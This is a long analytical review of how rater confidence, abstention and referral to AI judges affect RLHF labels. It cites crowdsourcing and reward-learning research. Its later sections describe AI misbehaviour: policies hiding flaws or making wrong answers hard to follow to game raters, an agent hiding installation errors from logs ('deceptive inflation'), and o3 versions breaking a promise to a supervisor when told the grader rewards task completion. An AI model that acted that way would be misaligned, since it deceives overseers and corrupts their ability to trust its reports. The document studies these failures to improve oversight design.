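In batch A, a confident approval multiplies the odds by 11.2 and a less confident one by 2.1. In batch B, both multiply them by 3. An overconfident rater's confident approvals automatically have less influence, because a high *F*₂ lowers their multiplier.

The method needs no gold labels. It first guesses the right answers from the workers' votes, then estimates each worker's rates from that guess and uses the rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

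The researchers asked 100 people to choose between two names for each of ten bird pictures and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They counted a rating as high if it was above that person's median. With five people per picture, the method was clearly more accurate than a majority vote, but with 50 the two were equally accurate. In a second experiment, 42 people answered yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, 120 in all. Using confidence again helped with about five answers per question but not with ten.

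With five answers, the best version for general knowledge treated everyone's confidence as equally informative. The researchers suggest this was because people's average confidence varied less in this experiment. That explanation is not fully convincing, since using each person's median had already removed most differences in average confidence. A simpler possibility is that there were too few answers to estimate separate rates for everyone.

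Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, collected confidence ratings on 290 questions about state capitals, general knowledge and whether skin lesions were malignant. Their published comparisons imply that weighting votes by confidence produced about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

These results suggest that confidence is worth collecting when a developer has only a few labels per output, as is usual in training. But in both studies the majority was presumably right on most questions. Baba warns in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that most methods for estimating workers' reliability often fail when the majority is wrong. The method by Oyama and colleagues starts from people's votes, so when most people get a question wrong, it can rate those who got it right as unreliable.

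### When the surest people are wrong

People tend to be more confident in the answers that most people give. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), people judged on their own which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and rated their confidence. Koriat adjusted the ratings so that nobody won merely by using higher numbers, then matched people in pairs and took the more confident person's answer to each question. The table shows the share of correct answers.

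| | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident person | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Less confident person | 79.2% | 31.9% |
| Person with the better overall score | 82.5% | 26.6% |

Using the more confident person's answer was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions most people got right, but less accurate than either member on questions most people got wrong. On these misleading questions, using the less confident person's answer would have been best.

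Koriat proposes that people answer by calling to mind a few clues and feel confident if the clues agree. Asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, most people think of clues that favor Sydney, such as its size and fame. People who choose Canberra have often thought of these clues too, so they are less sure than those who choose Sydney, who have little to contradict them. Since people draw on much the same clues, confidence shows how popular an answer is likely to be, and it indicates the truth only as far as the popular answer is right. Koriat calls this the "consensuality principle". His later *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (2015) applies it to groups with the "amplification hypothesis", which says that if the most confident members dominate a decision, the group strengthens the majority's tendency, whether right or wrong.

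Weighting by confidence could also reinforce approval of a persuasive wrong argument, if most raters notice its strong points and few notice the flaw. Programs are somewhat different, because a rater who has seen one fail a test has nearly conclusive evidence that it is wrong. A confident rejection of a program may therefore deserve much more weight than a confident approval.

Ordinary confidence weights may be too weak to overcome a majority. If seven of ten raters approve a wrong program, the three rejections need more than 7/3 (about 2.33) times the average weight of the approvals to outweigh them. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the ratio cannot exceed 2, so the approvals still prevail. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, 90% of programmers approved one subtly wrong assertion, so the rejections would have needed more than nine times the average weight of the approvals.

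Some researchers would rather judge raters by consistency than by stated confidence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers from people who have no real opinion. Such answers often change when the same question is asked again. In their data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This may help against careless ratings, but it would miss a rater who overlooks the same bug every time, because that rater's answers are consistent.

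A developer who knew which outputs mislead most raters could trust the less confident raters on those outputs. When Koriat's study appeared, The Psychologist reported that psychologist Ralph Hertwig had asked whether any cues could identify questions that mislead most people in advance.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues found such a cue in what people expect others to say. They ask each person for an answer and for an estimate of the share of other people who will give each answer. Their rule then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

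The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual number is lower, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that no formula using only votes and confidence can always give the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof uses two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. The next table applies their numbers to two programs.

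| | Wrong program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who approve | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who approve | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who reject | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of how many will approve | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Reject | Approve |

The two cases differ in what raters know about programs of each kind. In the first case, 58% of the programs are correct, and raters would approve 95% of the correct ones and 67% of the wrong ones. In the second, only 33% are correct, and raters would approve 67% of the correct ones and 17% of the wrong ones. These differences happen to cancel out in the confidence ratings, but they still show in the predictions, because a rater who knows that most people approve even wrong programs of the first kind will expect many approvals.

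On the 290 questions with confidence ratings, the rule produced 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. On general knowledge, the reduction was only 14%, partly because people tended to predict nearly even splits on those questions, which left the rule fewer chances to overturn the majority.

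To use the rule with AI outputs, a developer would have to ask each rater one more question, such as "What share of other raters will approve this program?" Some raters would also have to notice the error and realize that others will miss it. If nobody tests the customer-charge function with a refund, everyone approves it and the rule cannot reveal the bug. Raters who cannot guess what others will do are less of a problem, because they will tend to predict an even split, which only moves the result closer to a majority vote.

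A developer could also use the predictions to reward honest answers without gold labels. Prelec and colleagues recommend the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for predicting the votes accurately and for giving answers that are more common than predicted. Raters could not then earn more just by claiming to be certain, whereas they could under the programming bonus that Wen and colleagues used.

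The bigger obstacle is the number of raters. If 30 raters each spent ten minutes on a program, one verdict would take five hours of work. For the same money, a developer could often pay an expert to test the program thoroughly and produce a gold label. The rule is more attractive for outputs that nobody can check conclusively, such as a disputed reading of a law, but Prelec and colleagues did not test whether raters can predict one another's mistakes about AI outputs.

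## Would letting raters abstain reduce false approvals?

A rater abstains by giving no verdict on an output. In training, this is like giving a label a weight of zero, except that the rater chooses which labels to leave out. Abstaining lowers the share of approvals that are false only if, among the outputs raters would otherwise approve, they abstain more often on wrong ones than on correct ones. Wen and colleagues' raters could answer "unsure", but the bonus for judging programs penalized that answer, so their results don't show how people would use the option if it paid fairly.

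### When is it worth abstaining?

The standard answer comes from research on pattern recognition, where Chow published it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*. A rater who thinks an output has a chance *p* of being correct expects to lose 1 − *p* by approving it, *p* by rejecting it and *c* by abstaining. Chow's rule is to choose the smallest of these losses:

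$$\text{approve if } p>1-c\qquad\text{abstain if } c\le p\le 1-c\qquad\text{reject if } p<c$$

If *c* is 0.2, the rater should approve outputs that are more than 80% likely to be correct, reject those that are less than 20% likely, and abstain on the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require the exact probability. The rater should approve an output whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be correct, so a single "unsure" button could be enough to follow the rule. If *c* is above 0.5, the rater should never abstain, because even a guess is right half the time.

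Costs can vary by output and by type of mistake. The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining vary from case to case, so it could be low for a program that an expert can judge in a minute. If a false approval does four times as much harm as a false rejection, the rater should approve only when 4(1 − *p*) is less than *c*. With *c* at 0.2, this raises the cutoff for approval from 80% to 95%.

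Lowering *c* reduces errors but also leaves fewer labels, a trade that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes as having diminishing returns. An output at the edge of the abstention range has a chance *c* of getting the wrong verdict. Abstaining on another 100 outputs at that edge therefore prevents nearly 50 errors when *c* is close to 0.5, but about five when *c* is 0.05.

All this assumes that *p* is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. For people rating programs, that could mean requiring more confidence to approve than to reject, because rejections often rest on a failed test.

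### Dropping the doubtful approvals

If the raters in the two batches had abstained on every output they approved with 75% confidence, only the approvals marked 100% would remain.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| True approvals kept | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False approvals kept | 15 of 50 | 56 of 80 |
| Share of all approvals kept | 57% | 70% |
| False share before | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| False share after | 17.6% | 44.4% |

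In batch A, abstention nearly halves the false share. The developer would need about 76% more ratings to get back to 150 approvals, of which about 26 would be false instead of 50. In batch B, the developer loses 54 approvals and gains nothing, the same effect as dropping 30% of the approvals at random.

The developer could use Chow's rule to identify the problem with batch B, but only after checking approvals against gold labels. With *c* at 0.2, the developer would keep batch A's approvals marked 100% confident, of which 82% were right, and set aside the others. The developer would set aside all 180 approvals in batch B, where accuracy was 56% at both confidence levels.

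There is some evidence that people's doubts can be informative enough for abstention to reduce false approvals. In Khan and colleagues' debate study, judges' verdicts were more accurate once the researchers dropped the less confident ones. But those judges had heard both sides argued, and they did not choose to abstain. Raters given an "unsure" button might use it more or less often than one would expect from their confidence ratings.

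A cutoff that worked on a small sample may have done so by chance. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) address this problem for AI judges in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, and their method would also work for raters' marks. Using a sample with gold labels, they count the errors among the verdicts that a cutoff would accept and calculate the highest true error rate still plausible given that count. They then choose the cutoff that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this upper limit below a target.

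For batch A, 15 errors in 85 approvals give an upper limit of about 26% on the error rate at 95% confidence, compared with the measured 17.6%. To be assured that at most 20% of the remaining approvals were false, a developer would need a sample with about 800 such approvals and the same share of errors. As with recalibration, each new version of the model would require a new sample. Trying many cutoffs also weakens the assurance, so Badshah and colleagues report a stricter version as well, which corrects for the number of cutoffs tried.

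### What should happen to an abstention?

A developer can discard an abstention, record it as a tie, count it as a rejection or send the output to a stronger judge. This choice can change which outputs the reward model scores highest.

In an invented example, 100 raters judge each of three kinds of output. The reward model can tell the kinds apart but not the outputs within a kind. For single verdicts, a tie counts as a soft label of 0.5. The stronger judge is right 90% of the time on every kind.

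| | Correct but hard to check | Wrong and dubious | Wrong but persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve / unsure / reject | 40 / 50 / 10 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 60 / 10 / 30 |
| Score if discarded | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Score if a tie | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Score if a rejection | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Score if a stronger judge decides | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

If abstentions are discarded, only the raters who felt sure determine the score, and most of them were right about the correct outputs. But only 50 labels remain for those outputs, compared with 90 for the persuasive wrong ones, so the correct outputs have less influence on training. If nearly all raters abstain on some kind of output, the reward model has to score it by extrapolating from outputs that were easier to judge.

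Recording ties pulls every score toward 0.5. The reward model learns the same average as if the unsure raters had flipped a coin, which here erases the difference between the correct outputs and the persuasive wrong ones.

Counting abstentions as rejections gives the worst result in this example, because the persuasive wrong outputs then score higher than the correct ones. Wen and colleagues treat "unsure" similarly, which is reasonable for measuring how many wrong outputs people approve. In training, though, it would penalize any output that is hard to check and reward the policy for not raising doubts.

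The stronger judge produces the widest gap in score between correct and persuasive wrong outputs, but it requires an extra judgment for every abstention. It can lower the score of persuasive wrong outputs only slightly, because only ten raters in 100 were unsure about them. Their score stays at or above 0.60 under all four treatments.

### "Unsure", "equally good" and "neither is valid"

When raters compare two answers, an abstention is easy to confuse with a tie. If a rater judges two greetings equally friendly, that is a tie, and the reward model should learn to score them about the same. A rater who can't follow either of two proofs has no judgment to record, and if only one proof is correct, recording a tie trains the reward model to ignore the difference.

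Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show how real ties can enter the training. They use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model from 1967. If Δ is the score of one answer minus that of the other, the chances that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer or calls a tie are

$$P(\text{prefer})=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}}\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\theta^2-1}{(1+\theta e^{-\Delta})(1+\theta e^{\Delta})}$$

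The number *θ* describes how readily raters call ties. At *θ* = 1, raters never call ties, and the model reduces to the ordinary one. At *θ* = 2, they call a tie on a third of evenly matched pairs and on 15% of pairs whose scores differ by 2. The loss for a recorded tie is −log *P*(tie), which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

If raters who see a tie are forced to choose and do so at random, the reward model underestimates how much better the better answer is. The effect is small when *θ*, which reflects how often raters see ties, is 2, and a real difference of 1 looks like 0.90. When *θ* is 10, meaning raters would call a tie on 82% of evenly matched pairs, the same difference looks like 0.36. The researchers found that training with ties worked better than training without them, but AI models supplied the tie labels because few datasets of human comparisons include ties. The model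 can't represent a rater who doesn't know which answer is better, so a developer who records "unsure" as a tie would be giving it false information.

Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or choose "Neither response is valid". They could not choose "unsure" or "equally good", so a rater who had no idea which of two programs worked would have had to pick one of the available options, most likely "slightly better".

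Ties still appeared in the data because the researchers averaged the ratings, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, and rounded the result. If two raters called answer A slightly better and a third called B slightly better, the pair became a tie, although nobody had judged the answers equal. The raters might have had different tastes, or they might have been guessing. The researchers released the tied pairs but did not use them to train reward models.

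They treated "neither is valid" more strictly and removed a pair if even one of its three to five raters chose that option. This veto suits errors that most people miss. If one rater in ten notices that both programs are broken, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five raters will notice, whereas a majority vote would nearly always miss the problem. Removing the pair also discards information, since a reward model trained on verdicts on single outputs could have learned from both rejections.

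How often raters hedge may also depend on which company supplies them. In the multilingual part of the dataset, preferences clustered around zero, while in the general, science and code parts they clustered around "better". Different companies supplied the raters, and the researchers suggest that one may have trained its raters to give strong judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who adds an "unsure" button could have the same problem if a supplier discourages raters from using it.

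### Paying people to skip

Raters who earn nothing for skipping will guess. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, therefore assume that an "unsure" costs the developer as much as a label, and ask when the option still saves money. Without it, the number of raters needed for a reliable majority vote grows roughly in proportion to the expression on the left below. With it, the number grows in proportion to the one on the right:

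$$\frac{1}{(2\mu-1)^2}\qquad\qquad\frac{1}{\eta\,(2T-1)^2}$$

Here *μ* is the raters' average accuracy, and *η* is the share of raters whose accuracy is at least *T*; the rest abstain. If raters are right 60% of the time on average, the left expression is 25. If 30% of them are right at least 80% of the time, the right expression is about 9, so paying the other 70% to abstain is probably worthwhile. If the minimum accuracy among the best 30% is only 65%, the right expression is 37, and the developer would do better to let everyone answer.

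This calculation assumes that the raters who abstain are less accurate than those who don't. It also assumes that *μ* is above one half, which excludes the outputs that fool most raters.

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment scheme that gives workers a higher expected bonus for skipping a question than for answering it when their confidence is below a chosen threshold *T*. The developer hides some questions with gold labels in the task. On each of these, a right answer multiplies the worker's bonus by 1/*T*, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and a skipped question leaves it unchanged. If a worker has a chance *p* of being right, answering multiplies the expected bonus by *p*/*T*, which increases it only if *p* is greater than *T*. With *T* at 0.75, a rater who is 60% sure would lose a fifth of the expected bonus by guessing.

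In one version, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three hidden questions the rater answers correctly. That sets *T* at one half, which is useful when there are many possible answers. For a verdict of correct or incorrect, *T* has to be higher, since a guess is right half the time.

A simpler scheme adds payments instead of multiplying them. If Wen and colleagues had paid $7 instead of $2 for marking a program "unsure", and kept their other payments the same, raters would have earned the most by choosing "unsure" whenever they were less than 75% sure. But a rater could have earned $7 per program by marking every one "unsure" without looking at it.

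Multiplying the scores for each question, instead of adding them, makes it less profitable to skip or guess on everything. With three hidden questions and *T* at 0.75, someone who skips everything gets 42% of the maximum bonus, compared with 75% under the additive scheme. Someone who guesses on every two-choice question gets 12.5% on average instead of 50%. Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can eliminate the bonus for skipping everything without giving workers who know none of the answers a reason to guess. The multiplying scheme also wipes out the whole bonus after a single mistake, so cautious raters may skip more than the developer intended.

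Shah and Zhou tested the scheme in 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The nine tasks included recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and copying license plates from photographs. For each task, 35 people received ordinary pay for right answers, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could either skip or state one of two confidence levels. Workers completed 945 tasks in total.

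Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower. The drop in errors is weak evidence on its own, because a skipped question can't count as an error. The researchers also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks, so that skips mattered only if other workers' answers didn't make up for them. In most cases the majority vote was more accurate when workers could skip, often with half as many errors or fewer.

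The experiment introduced the option to skip and the new payment together, so it can't separate their effects. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary, because people who have only a few minutes with a payment rule and a few cents at stake may not work out the best strategy. Labeling dog breeds also differs more fundamentally from rating AI outputs, because people usually know when they don't recognize a breed, but raters have no reason to skip a program that passes every test they can think of.

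### Could an AI judge take the referred cases?

Sending doubtful outputs to experts is expensive, so a developer might send them to another AI model. In most research on such referrals, an AI judge refers the cases instead of a human rater, but the research does report how many cases the judge refers and how many errors those cases contain.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap commercial judge called JEV, which returns a verdict and a probability for it without explanation. If the probability is at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to OpenAI's GPT-6, which decides without seeing JEV's verdict. The researchers fixed the cutoff in advance and applied it to 1,610 pairs of answers from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the latter a harder set of questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and code.

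| | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV's accuracy alone | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| Share of pairs referred | 25% | 65% |
| Share of JEV's errors among referred pairs | 82% | 90% |
| Accuracy with referral | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6's accuracy alone | 92.4% | 93.0% |

Across both sets, referral was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. JEV's low-confidence ratings were therefore much more informative than those of most human raters in earlier studies. But a cutoff that suits one kind of question may not suit another. For two new sets of questions, the researchers used 100 labeled pairs from each to choose stricter cutoffs of 0.95 and 0.99. Referral then matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6.

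JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. Among its verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong on such pairs, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate. On general answers without reference text, JEV and two GPT models were close to chance at spotting made-up content, yet their average confidence was above 90%. An AI judge can therefore be highly confident even when it misses the polished errors that mislead people.

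Earlier judges did worse than GPT-6, according to Tian, Han and colleagues' *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested 14 older models on JudgeBench. GPT-4o was right on about 50% of the pairs, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The best model was right on 77% and still had an error of 12 points. GPT-6 has since reached 93% on the same benchmark, but a developer using an older or smaller model should check its stated confidence before relying on it.

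A judge can also look for more evidence before abstaining. In the system by Badshah and colleagues, an unsure judge searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it flags the case for human review. With a target error rate of 20%, one judge decided about 45% of a set of trivia questions without searching. The researchers did not carry out the human review, so their results don't show whether people could have resolved the flagged cases.

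Some AI judges are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Three other models were 6.6, 13.7 and 15.7 points less confident in their wrong rejections than in their correct acceptances.

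Those mistakes were false rejections, not false approvals. The models caught more than 99% of the planted errors, and the reviews always contained the evidence for them, so the experiment can't show how confident the models would be when approving a well-hidden error. The comparison is also between rejections and acceptances, but a developer deciding which rejections to recheck would need to know whether the models are less confident in wrong rejections than in right ones.

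False rejections still matter for referral. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of the good recommendations. It rejected 96% when the recommendation also came with a long account of how carefully someone had checked it. Referring abstentions to such a judge would be almost the same as counting them as rejections. Naming the restaurant in each review lowered the 96% to 65%. A developer could also remove the policy's account of its own checking before referring an output to the judge.

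Even a good judge can correct only the false approvals it reviews. Suppose a judge that is right 90% of the time decides all the approvals marked 75% in the two batches. The false share falls to 16% in batch A and 38% in batch B, where the judge doesn't review 56 false approvals because they were marked 100%. If the same judge checked every approval and the developer kept only those the judge agreed with, the false share would fall to 5% and 8%, but the developer would also lose ten true approvals in each batch.

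Checking everything may well be affordable. Li and colleagues put GPT-6's fee at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, far less than the cost of a person's time. But the 5% and 8% figures depend on the judge's errors being independent of the raters'. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 also made 15 of JEV's 75 errors, so referring those cases from one to the other could not have corrected them. The researchers did not measure how often an AI judge and human raters are misled by the same output.

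## Would a model trained on these labels learn to exploit them too?

Weighting labels and letting raters abstain change how a developer uses verdicts on existing outputs. In repeated training, however, raters judge new outputs each round, and the policy learns to produce more of whatever scored well. A rule that screens out many false approvals in the first round may screen out fewer by the third, because the policy has moved toward the errors the rule lets through.

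### When does admitting uncertainty pay?

Suppose a policy can answer a hard question in two ways. Raters approve a polished answer with probability *r* and otherwise reject it, while an openly uncertain answer makes them abstain. An approval earns 1, a rejection −*k* and an abstention *a*. The polished answer earns *r* − *k*(1 − *r*) on average, so the uncertain answer earns more if

$$r<\frac{a+k}{1+k}$$

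If *r* is 0.6 and *a* is 0, the polished answer earns 0.2 when *k* is 1, more than the 0 for abstaining. When *k* is 2, it earns −0.2, less than abstaining.

Researchers already use rewards of this form to teach models to say "I don't know", but they check the answers automatically, so *r* is the chance that the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual version, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that with a penalty of 1, declining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model would be right less than half the time.

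When people give the verdicts, accuracy matters only through its effect on *r*. If a share *q* of the polished answers is correct, and raters approve a share *H*₁ of correct answers and *F*₁ of wrong ones, then

$$r=qH_1+(1-q)F_1$$

Suppose *q* is 20% and *H*₁ is 80%. Let *F*₁ be 46.7%, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task before training with the general reward. Then *r* is 0.53. With *k* at 2 and *a* at 0, the cutoff is 0.67, so admitting uncertainty has a higher expected reward than the polished answer. The policy could make the polished answer the better choice again by raising its accuracy on these questions from 20% to 60%, or by raising the false approval rate from 47% to 63%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the false approval rate rose to 70.2%. That would lift *r* to 0.72, and the developer would then need a *k* above 2.6 to give admitting uncertainty the higher expected reward.

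A higher penalty also strengthens the incentive to make wrong answers hard to follow, because the reward depends on whether raters abstain, not on why. If raters approve a clumsy wrong answer 10% of the time, its average reward is −1.7 at *k* = 2. Rewriting it so that nobody can follow it makes raters abstain and raises the reward to 0. To encourage candor, a developer would have to award *a* only when the answer itself admits doubt.

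Rewarding abstentions too highly is also risky. At *k* = 2, an answer that raters approve 90% of the time earns 0.7 on average, so any *a* above 0.7 would favor vagueness even on easy questions. In models that can decline to answer, the change can be abrupt. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Granite declined almost no medical questions when declining earned −0.5 and all of them when it earned 0.3. According to *KARL* (2026), models often end up declining everything even with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The training compares several answers to the same question, so if the model declines every time, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing further.

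*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes such collapses. Its proposed fix resembles 2025 work by Damani and colleagues, who rewarded a model for correct answers and for accurate statements of confidence, which they scored with the Brier score. If human approval replaced correctness in that reward, the model would do best by stating the chance that a rater approves. In the example, it would state 72% confidence in answers that are right 20% of the time.

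### What each design rewards

Weighting labels by rater confidence rewards the policy for making raters more certain of their approvals. Suppose raters approve one kind of incorrect program 60% of the time. Half of the approvals have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 0.5, and rejections have an average weight of 0.75, so the reward model's score for these programs is 0.60. If the policy removes whatever made the approving raters hesitate, all approvals get full weight and the score rises to 0.67. If it also makes the other raters less sure of their rejections, lowering their average weight to 0.5, the score rises to 0.75. Raters still approve 60% of the programs, so neither change would have raised the score without confidence weights.

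Weighting labels by rater confidence helps only while raters are less confident when they approve incorrect outputs than when they approve correct ones. A policy trained on these labels can get more reward by making raters just as confident in its incorrect outputs. Soft labels create a similar incentive, because greater rater confidence directly raises the score.

When raters can abstain, the policy's incentive depends on how the developer treats abstentions. The next table starts from the persuasive wrong outputs in the earlier example of 100 raters and shows two changes that a policy might learn. It could make the flaw harder to notice, so that 20 raters who would have rejected the output are unsure instead, or it could remove what made 10 raters unsure, so that they approve.

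| | Original output | Flaw better hidden | Doubts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve / unsure / reject | 60 / 10 / 30 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 70 / 0 / 30 |
| Score if abstentions are discarded | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Score if they are ties | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Score if they are rejections | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Score if a stronger judge decides them | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Discarding abstentions strongly rewards a model for hiding flaws, because raters who would have rejected the output abstain instead and are left out of the score. If only five raters in 100 give a verdict and four of them approve, the score is 0.80. Outputs that are hard to check therefore go largely uncorrected.

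If abstentions count as rejections, a model gains nothing from hiding flaws, but the gain from removing raters' doubts is largest. This encourages answers that are easy to check, which a developer wants, but also answers that only look easy to check, such as a program with a neat set of tests that omits the case where it fails.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what it did. The rater sees something like a log file, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the model's work by its expected value under that belief. Let *G* be the true value of what happened and *G*_obs the value the rater expects. Even with unlimited labels, ordinary RLHF trains the policy to maximize the average of *G*_obs. The rater can overrate or underrate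 the work:

$$E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)\qquad E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can fail compared with the truly best policy. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overrates it more. In "overjustification", the rater underrates the policy less than the best policy, but its work is worth less, as when an employee spends so long documenting a job that little of it gets done. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and would not select one that is, the selected policy must fail in at least one of these ways. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

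In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the rater assigns probability *p* to a failed installation with a hidden error, and 1 − *p* to the agent having skipped the program. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 and skipping 0. The rater then values the missing entry at −6*p*, so the agent gets a higher rating for hiding an error than for leaving it visible when *p* is below 5/6.

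The researchers ran such cases with a simulated rater. With *p* at 50%, the agent hid its errors, which is deceptive inflation. Raising *p* to 90% stopped this but led to overjustification, as the agent attempted an installation that would succeed only one time in ten. Skipping it would have been better, but the more suspicious rater would have taken the silent log for a hidden failure.

The feedback in this theory already reflects all of the rater's doubt, much as an ideal soft label would, but the failures still occur. Recording confidence alone therefore can't remove the incentive to mislead, because the policy still gains by making the rater less doubtful. Lang and colleagues note an exception for a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, since that rater would value its work correctly on average.

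No rater knows that much, but developers could tell raters more about the current policy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that a single video about what an agent could do significantly changed people's preferences. It suggests repeating such briefings during training, with examples from the latest policy. A briefing for people who rate programs could show errors that earlier raters missed.

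### Correcting for what raters believed

A developer who knows how raters interpret what they see could also work backward from their feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. It led to the best action in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It did not for the agent that hid its errors at *p* = 50%. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer could not tell from the feedback how much the rater minded the suppression.

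Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the program works", because nobody imagines every possible course of events. The rater's feedback is the sum of each feature's value times how strongly the rater believes it to be present. The true value uses how strongly it is actually present:

$$\text{feedback}=\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i\qquad\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

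Here *R* is the value of a feature, ε is the rater's belief, and λ is the truth. Suppose a rater cares only about whether a program works, is 80% sure that it does, and gives it 8 points. A working program must then be worth 10 points to that rater, so if the program fails, it should earn 0 instead of 8.

Confidence marks could supply the 80% in this calculation, which would be better than using them as weights. But someone still has to find out whether the program works. Lang and Forré suggest using a very capable AI model to do this, and imitating the rater's beliefs with a special prompt or an earlier, weaker version of the same model. They call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. If only correctness matters, a model that could tell whether the program works would already be supplying gold labels. The method would be more useful for learning how much people care about things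 they sometimes misjudge.

It also requires raters to recognize each kind of fault at least sometimes. If no rater ever suspects that a program mishandles refunds, the ratings contain no information about how much refunds matter.

### Do models learn what their grader wants?

A policy can exploit a labeling rule without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards might adapt faster. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

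The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the work.

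| Share of runs in which the model broke the promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents said the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On questions of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or the company's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and the evidence for it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

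The grader in these documents is a computer program, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn comparable facts about human raters. If they do, a model trained on text about developers discarding "unsure" labels might start producing confusing outputs on purpose, before training had rewarded any.

### Training for answers that people can check

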